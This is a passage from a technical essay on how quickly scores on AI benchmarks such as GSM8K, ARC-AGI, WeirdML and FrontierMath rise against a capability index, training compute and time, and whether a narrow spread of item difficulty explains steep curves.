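Computer-use and vision benchmarks are therefore the most likely to look misleadingly shallow against a general index. The evidence for SWE-Bench Verified and GeoBench is weaker, because neither is among the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component. That component was also only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. Burnham filled in the many missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which could have hidden some real specialisation.

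A more specialised axis should reduce the scatter. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives a model a score on one of them only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. But the fewer benchmarks an index contains, the more each one influences the axis that researchers use to judge its steepness.

The general index has a milder form of this problem. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit. Similarly, a large group of similar benchmarks pulls the index towards the skill they share. Their scores then scatter less around their curves, which makes the benchmarks look steeper. Lewis suspects this happened when developers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards, but calls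 the evidence far from conclusive.

The capability index may also partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard of language models. Standard factor models, which psychologists use to infer human abilities from test scores, produced one dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separated size from skills fitted the results better and predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately. If a capability index behaves like that factor, a benchmark's slope partly measures how fast scores rise with model size.

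### The assumption of a common shape

The slopes also depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues tried a cut-off straight line instead, and it fit their data slightly better, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. Both versions had 253 parameters and did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit.

Straight lines and logistic curves give similar estimates of relative steepness when scores are near the middle. Between 140 and 150 ECI points, the predicted score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. With straight lines, ARC-AGI would be 2.35 times as steep, close to the logistic estimate of 2.5. The choice matters much more when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose the stronger of two models scores 5% on one benchmark and 52% on another, while the weaker scores 1% and 48%. With straight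 lines, the two benchmarks are equally steep. With logistic curves, the first is about ten times as steep as the second.

The width of a curve's rise from 10% to 90% depends on its shape as well as its slope at the midpoint. A logistic curve with slope parameter α takes 4.39/α units to make this rise. A straight line with the same midpoint slope takes 3.2/α units, or 27% less.

Lewis makes a more fundamental objection, which applies to any curve. The formula multiplies the slope by the gap between capability and difficulty, so when scores on newer benchmarks rise quickly, the models may be improving fast or the benchmarks may be steep. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing benchmarks that were used to test some of the same models, but only if they assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched.

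To see what depends on this assumption, consider an easy benchmark with a midpoint of 1 and a hard one with a midpoint of 3, both with a slope of 4. Each has a width of 1.10 units. Now describe every model's capability by exp(C) instead of C, and call this new number C′. The formula for the score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (exp(D) / C′)⁴)

This is also a smooth S-shaped curve, and it predicts exactly the same score for every model. The two benchmarks rise equally fast on the first scale, but on the second, the easy one takes 3.1 units to go from 10% to 90% and the hard one takes 23.2, more than seven times as many. Collecting more scores could not show which scale is right, because both give the same predictions.

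The usual choice is the scale on which all the curves are logistic. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But there is no strong reason to expect all benchmarks to have the same shape of curve. Under the difficulty-spread account, the shape should differ depending on whether difficulties are evenly spaced, clustered or long-tailed.

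### Why model rankings are safer than widths

Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad order of the models. This is because applying any strictly increasing function to a set of numbers leaves their order unchanged, as *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves. For example, replacing C with exp(C) changes the distances between models but not their order.

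Rankings also stay similar under quite large changes to the method. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents on individual tasks, includes an index that assumes all tasks have the same slope. Across 74 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, even though the two indices use different sets of benchmarks. The correlations for programming and mathematics were almost the same. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is robust, but it doesn't help confirm the ECI's slopes, because the index in *Messier* doesn't estimate slopes.

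Model rankings still change somewhat with the choice of anchor benchmark. When *The Price of Intelligence* compared versions of its index that used different anchors, the median correlation between their rankings was 0.81, which is low enough that models of similar capability can easily change places.

A width is a distance between two points on the capability axis, so stretching part of the axis changes it. But if one benchmark's climb from 10% to 90% lies entirely inside another's, it is the narrower of the two on any version of the axis that keeps the models in the same order. For example, WeirdML's fitted curve goes from 10% to 90% between about 118 and 173 ECI points, while ARC-AGI's does so between about 135 and 156. Changing the spacing of the scale could alter how much wider WeirdML is, but it would still be wider. This assumes that the fits place the 10% and 90% points correctly,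 which is doubtful wherever few models have scores near them.

A comparison between an easy benchmark and a hard one lacks this protection if their climbs do not overlap, so claims about steepness are most reliable for benchmarks of similar difficulty.

### What controlled model families and item-level data add

If models differ only in training compute, researchers can plot scores against that measured quantity instead of an estimated axis. Such models also share a training recipe, so differences in specialisation should cause less scatter. The LLaMA families of Ho and colleagues are too small to trace a whole curve. Researchers could use Truong and colleagues' thousands of checkpoints, from models of 14 sizes, to draw a separate curve for each mixture of training data and check whether the same benchmark is steeper for some mixtures than for others.

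These models had at most 1 billion parameters, so current frontier benchmarks are far too hard for them, and their scores would cover only the flat beginning of the curve. A logarithmic compute axis is also still a choice, though the way prediction error falls with compute provides some justification for it that doesn't depend on the benchmark scores.

Item-level results let researchers estimate the spread of item difficulties directly, while a benchmark's slope gives only indirect evidence of it. Truong and colleagues found that the standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, the harder of the two ARC sets. Comparing these figures requires care, because the abilities for each benchmark came from a separate fit and the units may differ.

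Estimating difficulties may not require many models. Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models, chosen to cover a wide range of capability, up to 32 times each per item. The estimated difficulties remained stable when they left out one model at a time. Item sharpness is harder to estimate. In simulations with 100 equally sharp questions, Truong and colleagues recovered difficulties almost perfectly from two models when they knew each model's probability of success on each question. When sharpness also varied, the errors were much larger.

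The problem of flat ends also affects single items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the fit obtains an item's difficulty by dividing one estimated number by the item's sharpness. If the sharpness is close to zero, a tiny error in it can change the difficulty enormously, and a single such item can dominate the average for a whole subject. It could also inflate the standard deviation, so a few of these items might make a benchmark's difficulties appear widely spread when most are similar.

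Such items occur in widely used benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) plots three items from MMLU. Success on one correlated at 0.84 with overall performance on the benchmark. For the other two, the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of MMLU did worse on these items. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) studies Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and finds that extremely difficult items tended to have lower estimated sharpness. These items may really be blunt, but they would also look blunt if no model in the sample were strong enough to solve them reliably.

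Researchers also have to assume a curve shape when they use item-level data. Lewis discusses a paradox raised by the psychologist Joel Michell: if every item were perfectly sharp, the results would show the order of the items and the models but not the distances between them. The usual methods infer those distances from how gradually the chance of success rises, so they have to assume a shape for that rise. The non-decreasing curves of Hu and colleagues avoid that assumption, so their widths are only distances along a ranking of models.

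Item-level results from a controlled model family would avoid this difficulty. If the family begins to solve one item at 10²¹ operations of training compute and another at 10²³, the items are two orders of magnitude apart, whatever the shape of their curves. Researchers could then measure both the spread of item difficulties and the width of the benchmark in orders of magnitude of compute, without first estimating a capability scale.

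## How much do benchmarks differ in steepness?

Among benchmarks where the best available models have already covered most of the range from floor to ceiling, the slowest climb took less than twice as long as the fastest, and the largest capability gain needed was only about a quarter more than the smallest. Some benchmarks where scores are still rising are slower. WeirdML, for example, requires about 2.6 times as large a gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index as ARC-AGI. The tables below mark a curve as incomplete if models have not yet covered most of its climb from 10% to 90%.

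### On the capability index

The width of a benchmark's curve can be calculated from a fitted slope, or read from the scores by subtracting the index value of a model near 10% from that of a model near 90%. Epoch AI's published scores allow the second method for two benchmarks. On GSM8K, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% with an index value of 96, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 90% with 122, a difference of 26 points. On the OTIS Mock AIME, Llama 3.1-405B scored 10% with an index value of 128, and GPT-5 scored 91% with 150, a difference of 22 points.

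| Benchmark | Basis | Width in ECI points | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | fitted slope of 0.21 | 21 | complete |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | fitted curve: 50% at 162, 95% at 176 | 21 | incomplete when fitted |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 10% at 128, 91% at 150 | 22 | complete |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 6% at 139, 27% at 150 | 24 | incomplete |
| GSM8K | 11% at 96, 90% at 122 | 26 | complete |
| WeirdML | fitted slope of 0.08 | 55 | incomplete |

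The two fitted slopes come from a newer version of the index than the scores do. The index's method changed on 4 November 2026, according to Alexander Barry's staff page at Epoch AI.

FrontierMath sorts its problems into four tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version's problems at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, and rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. On Tiers 1–3, this raises GPT-5's score from 27% to about 47% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 6% to about 11%. These two models were 11 ECI points apart, so if the upper half of the curve mirrors the lower half, the full width is about 24 points. Without the correction for faulty problems, it would be 28.

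The Tier 4 figure comes from *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that fits curves using Epoch AI's public code. The essay warns readers to be very cautious about the specific curves. It estimates that a score of 50% on Tier 4 locates a model on the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points, because the curve is so flat there.

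The same problem affects any width that relies on one model near each end. On GSM8K, pairing LLaMA-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (91% at 120 points) gives a width of 24 points, while pairing Baichuan-7B (9% at 92) with GPT-4o mini (91% at 126) gives 34. On the OTIS Mock AIME, starting from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9% at 134) instead of Llama 3.1-405B cuts the width from 22 to 16. GSM8K is wider than the OTIS Mock AIME under all of these choices. But the two climbs hardly overlap on the index, so the comparison depends on a point meaning the same at 100 as at 140.

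Epoch AI also had to decide in advance how much slopes were likely to vary. Its current method treats the logarithms of the slopes as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the standard deviation from the data, starting from a guess of about 0.5. At that value, two-thirds of benchmarks would have slopes within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one, and about one pair in six would differ by at least as much as WeirdML and ARC-AGI do. This spread is assumed rather than measured, but it affects the results because the method pulls poorly measured slopes towards the typical value. The published slopes may therefore vary less than the true ones.

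### On training compute

The four original LLaMA models, which share a training recipe and range from 7 to 65 billion parameters, scored 11%, 21%, 44% and 54% on GSM8K, from smallest to largest. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained the two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on about 1.4 trillion, so their training compute ranged from about 4 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²³ operations, a factor of 14. A logistic curve fitted to the four scores rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute. It would reach 90% at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times the compute of the largest model.

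That last step is an extrapolation, and it depends on the shape of the curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a different shape. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple, in 130 experiments, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed, they found that one formula described the scores well:

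−ln(score) = A / Fᵅ

F is the training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the score is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The left-hand side is 2.303 at a score of 10% and 0.105 at a score of 90%, a ratio of about 21.9. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of 21.9 raised to the power 1/α, which gives

width in orders of magnitude = 1.34 / α

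The width depends only on the exponent α, because A just shifts the curve along the compute axis. An exponent of 0.5 gives a width of 2.7 orders of magnitude, and an exponent of 0.25 gives 5.4. Unlike a logistic curve, this one approaches 100% more slowly than it leaves 0%.

The table shows both shapes applied to four model families in Epoch AI's data. The results for the last three depend on the assumption that the developer trained every model size on the same amount of text, so compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

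| Benchmark and model family | Scores, smallest to largest model | Width, logistic curve | Width, Krajewski formula | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaMA (7B to 65B) | 11% to 54% | 2.2 | 2.7 | upper part missing |
| GSM8K, LLaMA 2 (7B to 70B) | 17% to 70% | 2.0 | 2.1 | both ends missing |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5B to 32B) | 35% to 91% | 2.8 | 2.3 | lower part missing |
| OTIS Mock AIME, Llama 3.1 (8B to 405B) | 3% to 10% | 6 | 13 | almost all missing |

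No single model family covers GSM8K's whole rise, but LLaMA covers the lower half and Qwen2.5-Coder covers most of the rest. All six estimates fall between 2.0 and 2.8 orders of magnitude, so going from 10% to 90% takes roughly 100 to 600 times as much compute. The Qwen figures call for some caution because Ho and colleagues group the Qwen 2.5 family with distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs. The small Qwen models may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest.

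The width of the OTIS Mock AIME curve is hard to estimate from its flat start. The two curve shapes give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and even the lower one is probably too high. On the capability index, the scores of the smallest and largest of the same Llama 3.1 models imply a width of more than 40 points, about twice the 22 points found using later models. If the compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the true width is about 3 orders of magnitude, close to GSM8K's.

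A benchmark's curve against compute also depends on the training data. The Apple models were trained on a mixture of 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance at every budget up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, so GSM8K's width cannot be measured for those models.

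The training recipe can matter as much as a large increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues' largest models scored about 58% on GSM8K, as implied by the ratio of the absolute and relative errors reported for their predictions. None of these models used more than about 4 × 10²² operations in training, the same amount as LLaMA-7B, which scored 11%. LLaMA-65B used 14 times as much compute and scored 54%.

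This difference mainly reflects a shift in the midpoint, but the width may change too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a sigmoid that converts a model's prediction error on a benchmark into a score. Each combination of benchmark and training dataset needed its own fit, because the relation between error and score varied significantly with the data. A benchmark's width in compute therefore depends on both the benchmark and the training recipe.

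Steep curves are also harder to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The large models were midway up the curve on GSM8K, where a small error in the curve's position changes the predicted score a lot, but they had already reached about 93% on SciQ.

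### Over time

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, have risen from very low to very high since mid-2025. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

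These pairs of scores cover more than the range from 10% to 90%, while others cover less. To make them comparable, the table shows how long going from 10% to 90% would take if the log-odds of the score rose at a steady rate between the two dates. On ARC-AGI-2, the log-odds rose by 6.6 in 18 months. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of 4.39, which would take 12 months at that rate.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Earlier score | Later score | Months from 10% to 90% | Curve |
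|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | best available | 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 10 | complete, but revised |
| ARC-AGI-2 | best available | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 12 | complete |
| OTIS Mock AIME | best available | 10%, July 2024 | 91%, August 2025 | 12 | complete |
| ARC-AGI | best available, predicted scores | 14%, September 2024 | 91%, February 2026 | 18 | complete |
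| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | best available | 9%, December 2024 | 27%, August 2025 | 22 | incomplete |
| WeirdML | best available, predicted scores | 18%, March 2023 | 80%, June 2026 | 59 | incomplete |
| GSM8K | about 7 billion parameters | 11%, February 2023 | 84%, September 2024 | 22 | incomplete |
| MATH Level 5 | 13 billion parameters | 3%, 2022 | 94%, 2026 | 34 | complete |
| MMLU-Pro | 13 billion parameters | 15%, 2022 | 52%, 2026 | 78 | incomplete |

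The predicted scores for ARC-AGI and WeirdML combine their fitted slopes with Epoch AI's index values for the most capable model at each date. The figures for MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro use Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the best attainable scores at one model size. Those estimates are dated only by year, so the widths based on them could be off by several months. The FrontierMath rows account for the faulty problems in the first version, and the MMLU-Pro row accounts for a guessing score of 10%.

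Most of the rise in scores on the OTIS Mock AIME happened within five months, during which the first reasoning models came out. The best score went from 10% in July 2024 to 47% in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, and to 73% in December with o1. Reaching 91% took almost eight more months.

The Tier 4 result is hard to reconcile with the curve in *A benchmark is a sensor*, where a score of 97.6% corresponds to about 180 ECI points. The best model in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining the other 17 points would have taken more than a year, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about three months later. Either general capability jumped, or Tier 4 is steeper than the fitted curve, or the model improved more on this kind of mathematics than in general. Revising the tier may also have contributed, because the 5% score comes from the version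 with faulty problems and the 97.6% from the corrected one.

The rise in scores on older benchmarks is harder to date. Epoch AI's index leaves out models released before 2023, and the first version of GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K in March of that year. The best models' scores had therefore already risen before the data begin, so the index includes the rise only for smaller models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which fits four separate skills instead of one general capability, reports that many older question-answering benchmarks also lack scores from models released after mid-2024. Most of the scores were already around 90% by then.

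GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, is an older benchmark that developers still use. By late August 2026, 33 months after its release, the best score was 94.6%, well above the 81.2% of human domain experts. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K 17 months after that benchmark's release. These intervals do not show which benchmark is steeper, because models may start improving on a benchmark's questions before it is published or long after. The OTIS Mock AIME, for example, dates from December 2024, when o1 could already solve 73% of it.

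### Do the three axes rank benchmarks alike?

Large differences in steepness tend to appear on both the capability index and the time axis, but benchmarks with similar steepness can rank differently on the two. ARC-AGI has a width of 21 points on the index and the OTIS Mock AIME has a width of 22, but scores took about 18 months to rise on ARC-AGI and about 12 months on the OTIS Mock AIME. The best models gained capability at an uneven rate, so scores on two equally wide benchmarks can take different times to rise if they rise in different periods. The one-point difference in width between ARC-AGI and the OTIS Mock AIME is also smaller than the uncertainty in the widths.

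WeirdML rises much more slowly than ARC-AGI, taking 2.6 times as many index points and 3.3 times as many months. These two comparisons are not independent evidence, because both use the same fitted slopes. The ratio is larger in months because WeirdML's climb began earlier, when the best models were gaining only about 6 points a year.

There is too little data to rank benchmarks by compute. GSM8K is the only benchmark in the table for which the model families together cover most of the climb. Its width of 2.0 to 2.8 orders of magnitude could be smaller or larger than that of the OTIS Mock AIME, which might be about 3. The fits by Krajewski and colleagues are the best basis for a ranking because they use one recipe and one formula for all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks could then be ranked by their exponents, but only for that recipe, since Krajewski and colleagues caution that the exponents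 may change with the recipe.

Excluding the incomplete curves, the range is modest. The three remaining widths are 21 to 26 points on the index, or 16 to 34 allowing for the choice of models. The best available models took 10 to 18 months to complete each of the four full rises from low to high scores. The rise on MATH Level 5 took almost three years, but that figure is for models of a fixed size, so it leaves out part of the progress that the best models made.

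However, excluding incomplete curves also removes the slowest benchmarks. If a benchmark takes five years to go from 10% to 90% and models reached 10% in 2024, its curve cannot be complete before 2029. On a steep benchmark, models could have gone from 10% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. The benchmarks with complete curves are therefore mostly fast ones, and the less than twofold difference between them understates the true range.

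Comparing WeirdML and ARC-AGI only between scores of 20% and 80% avoids most of this problem. Epoch AI gives about 35 ECI points for this range on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, a difference of more than a factor of 2.5. WeirdML's range runs from about 128 to 163 points, and the best models had covered practically all of it by June 2026, so the comparison does not depend on guessing how the unfinished part of WeirdML's curve will look.

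## Do benchmarks with a narrower spread of difficulty rise faster?

There is too little evidence so far to say. A proper test would measure the difficulty spread and item sharpness of many benchmarks on one scale and compare them with the widths of the benchmarks' curves. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though several studies supply parts of it. The few usable comparisons within a benchmark slightly support the difficulty-spread account. Most comparisons between benchmarks are too indirect to count for or against it.

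### Item-level results from several benchmarks

Truong and colleagues come closest to testing this, because the thousands of checkpoints they studied all answered the same questions from ten benchmarks. They report how much the questions vary for three of the benchmarks. In HellaSwag, one of the three, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of difficulty | Standard deviation of sharpness |
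|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.55 | 0.61 |

If difficulty spread alone determined steepness, BoolQ would have the steepest curve and ARC Challenge the shallowest. Truong and colleagues give no widths, but nothing suggests that BoolQ rose quickly. When they sorted the models from weakest to strongest and the questions from easiest to hardest, ARC Challenge showed a smooth gradient from failure to success, but BoolQ and HellaSwag showed almost none. BoolQ and HellaSwag are also two of the three benchmarks on which their method failed to capture a trend.

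The narrow spreads may be a product of weak models, so this apparent evidence against the account may not hold. BoolQ has only two answer options, so a model that understands nothing has about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. A fit to such data places all the difficulties close together, even if the questions would differ a lot in difficulty for stronger models. The last column doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows how much sharpness varies within a benchmark, while the width depends mainly on average sharpness.

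The three spreads may also be in different units, but dividing each by a ln 10, where a is the rate at which ability rose with the logarithm of training compute, converts them all to orders of magnitude of compute. Because a can differ between benchmarks, the conversion could change their ranking. For example, if a were 0.20 for ARC Challenge and 0.05 for BoolQ, their spreads would be 1.2 and 1.7 orders of magnitude, so BoolQ would have the wider spread. Researchers could do this for all ten benchmarks with the existing data, although models this small complete only part of the rise from low to high scores on most benchmarks.

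In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks together, which put all the items on one scale from the start. MATH had the highest average sharpness and GSM8K the second highest, while MMLU ranked ninth and GPQA Diamond last. Hu and colleagues also found more gradual transitions on GPQA than on other benchmarks, so there is some agreement that sharpness differs between benchmarks.

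However, the joint fit used only 12 models, eight strong and four weak. In such data, an item looks very sharp if all the strong models solve it and all the weak ones fail, even if success would rise gradually among models of intermediate strength. Zhou and colleagues found a version of this problem when they selected the 1,000 sharpest items, because scores on those items hardly varied among the stronger models. Their ranking is therefore a rough guide to sharpness. It also covers the average difficulty of each benchmark but not the spread of difficulty.

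Other studies have many more models but no common scale. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates item difficulties for six benchmarks from the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark. It fits each benchmark separately and assumes that all items separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides difficulties for another six sets of problems but, like Sun and colleagues, rescales each set to run from 0 to 1. These estimates can rank the items within a benchmark, but they can't show which benchmark has the wider spread.

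### Groups of similar items against the whole benchmark

The account also predicts that scores on groups of similarly difficult items should rise faster than the score on the whole benchmark. This prediction is easier to test because a comparison within one benchmark avoids the problem of units.

Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easier and a harder half, which would be suitable for testing whether a narrower spread makes scores rise faster. In the earlier example with a total width of 2.29 units, each half should be about 1.6 units wide if the spread is 0.8 and the item width is 0.4, but about 2.1 if the spread is 0.4 and the item width is 0.8. Truong and colleagues drew curves for the harder halves but do not report whether these are steeper than the curves for the whole benchmarks.

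Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were not used in the sorting, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones. The differences in difficulty are therefore not due only to chance in the answers of the models used for sorting. Plotting each group's accuracy against model size would directly test the account.

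Problems can also be sorted independently of the models by using difficulty labels from people. *CurveShift* (2026) does this for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The average success rate across all the models in its data was 83% on the 322 easy problems, 45% on the 383 medium ones and 18% on the 350 hard ones.

If the three groups had equally steep logistic curves that differed only in their midpoints, these rates would make the curve for all 1,055 problems roughly 25% wider than the curve for any one group. The true figure is probably higher, because averaging over strong and weak models pulls the three rates closer together. Even so, differences between the groups would explain only part of the width. The rest would come from problems that poorly distinguish strong models from weak ones, or from differences in difficulty within each group.

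*CurveShift* tests whether the relation between difficulty and success changed shape around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It finds a difference between earlier and later models, both among models tested ten times and among frontier models tested once. If the shape did change, an item's sharpness is not fixed, and a benchmark's width could depend on whether its scores rose before or during the change.

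FrontierMath allows a small test of this on whole benchmarks. Tier 4 is a single tier, so its difficulty should be more uniform than that of Tiers 1–3 combined, and its curve should be steeper. As predicted, the estimated width is smaller for Tier 4 (21 index points) than for Tiers 1–3 (24). But both curves were incomplete when fitted, and the three-point difference is well within the uncertainty.

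Pooling the two sets with equal weight would give a width of about 27 points. Averaging two similar curves with different midpoints always produces a flatter one, so this result is not extra evidence for the account. Testing the account requires measuring how much of a real benchmark's width remains after sorting its items by difficulty.

Grouping questions by topic is a weaker test, because topics can be equally hard. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It grouped the questions using each model's own predictions, then calculated a score called harmony, which is high when the groups are similar in size and no group's accuracy is far from the average.

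Harmony measures differences in accuracy between groups relative to the typical gap between them, so it doesn't show how uniform the difficulty is. Three equally sized groups with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% get the same harmony as three with 30%, 60% and 90%. The groups also differ from model to model, so they don't provide a fixed subset whose rise could be plotted. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that larger models had lower harmony in the Qwen and Llama families and higher harmony in Gemma and OLMo. Either trend could occur under the account, because gaps between easy and hard groups should be small at first, widen in the middle of the climb and close again near the top.

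There is also evidence that progress can be mostly limited to problems of similar difficulty. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved most on neighbouring groups and less on more distant ones, where they sometimes did worse than before training. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics problems.

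This suggests a second reason uniform benchmarks might rise quickly. Training data of one difficulty could raise the score on nearly all the items of a uniform benchmark, while a varied benchmark would require data at several levels. A correlation between narrow spread and fast progress would therefore not prove that averaging item curves is the only cause. However, the experiments involved further training existing models on small datasets, and training a new model on a broad mixture may spread gains more evenly across difficulty levels.

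### Should the OTIS Mock AIME have been flatter than GSM8K?

Scores on the OTIS Mock AIME rose, if anything, faster than scores on GSM8K, with a width of 22 index points against 26. Yet the AIME problems run from accessible to very hard, while GSM8K contains only school arithmetic. The difference in width may come from the index itself, because the two benchmarks' scores rose over ranges of the index that hardly overlap. But there is no sign of the much flatter AIME curve that would be expected from its wider spread of difficulty.

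The widths also put an upper limit on the spreads. If difficulties are roughly normal, their standard deviation can be no more than the width divided by 2.56, even if every item is perfectly sharp. The limit is 8.6 index points for the OTIS Mock AIME and 10.2 for GSM8K. The best reasoning models gain about 14 points a year, so one standard deviation of AIME difficulty is at most about seven months of progress, though the same range of problems can look huge to a student.

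Kordi and colleagues provide direct evidence that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models. On GSM8K, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with the difficulty they estimated from models' answers. On MATH, which like the AIME consists of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. Answer length had a stronger correlation with difficulty on MATH, at 0.56, but on MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier. A description of how hard the AIME problems are for people is therefore weak evidence of how much their difficulty varies for models.

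Even when difficulty is measured by human performance, AIME problems may vary less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of American competition mathematics problems from the share of contestants who solved each one. The standard deviation was 0.24 on their scale from 0 to 1, but that figure covers contests ranging from the AMC 8, for younger pupils, to the Harvard-MIT tournament. The AIME is only one level in that range.

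GSM8K problems vary more in difficulty than the label "school arithmetic" suggests. Ding and colleagues tested six leading models from early 2024 on them and found that as the problems got harder, accuracy fell and the gaps between models grew. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell most gradually and Qwen1.5-110B's most steeply.

Several explanations can therefore account for the observed order. If the items of both benchmarks are equally sharp, GSM8K must have the larger spread. For example, a spread of 5 points on the OTIS Mock AIME would require a spread of about 7.4 on GSM8K. The spreads could also be equal, with GSM8K's items less sharp. Zhou and colleagues rank MATH just above GSM8K in sharpness, which fits this second explanation, but a difference of one rank in a study with 12 models is very weak evidence.

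A third possibility is that the first reasoning models improved more at mathematics than in general. If mathematical skill grew 1.3 times as fast as the general index while AIME scores were rising, a curve that is 29 points wide would look only 22 points wide. The OTIS Mock AIME would then be the flatter benchmark. Without item difficulties for both benchmarks on one scale, this pair is not evidence for or against the account.

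### Templated questions and saturation

Akhtar and colleagues cover far more benchmarks than any of these studies, but they did not measure how fast scores rise. They took the five best scores on each of 60 benchmarks and divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best by its standard error. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart.

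Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 benchmarks that used templated questions, such as "What is the capital of …?" with different countries filled in, with 46 that did not. This comparison seems relevant to difficulty spread. If templated questions are all about equally hard, and a narrower spread makes scores rise faster, the templated benchmarks should rise faster. The two groups did not differ significantly in saturation (p = 0.10). When all the properties were analysed together, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets less so. Templating, answer format and whether the test data were public had no reliable effect.

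The comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. With groups of 14 and 46, the averages have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.85 standard deviations only four times out of five.

Templating is also a poor proxy for uniform difficulty. A template for multiplying two numbers can generate anything from 7 × 8 to the product of two 20-digit numbers, and experts can write very different questions that are about equally hard. Akhtar and colleagues had another reason to expect templated benchmarks to saturate sooner: models might learn to exploit the repeated patterns.

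The larger problem is that a steep curve can make the saturation index either low or high. This example uses the fitted slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and assumes that each benchmark has 400 items and that its five best models span 5 index points of capability. If the five models are centred on the midpoint, the saturation index is 0.06 for ARC-AGI and 0.67 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI's index is lower because its curve is steeper, so the same differences in capability produce larger differences in score. Once the models are 25 to 30 points past the midpoint, the index is 0.97 for ARC-AGI and 0.87 for WeirdML, although neither slope has changed.

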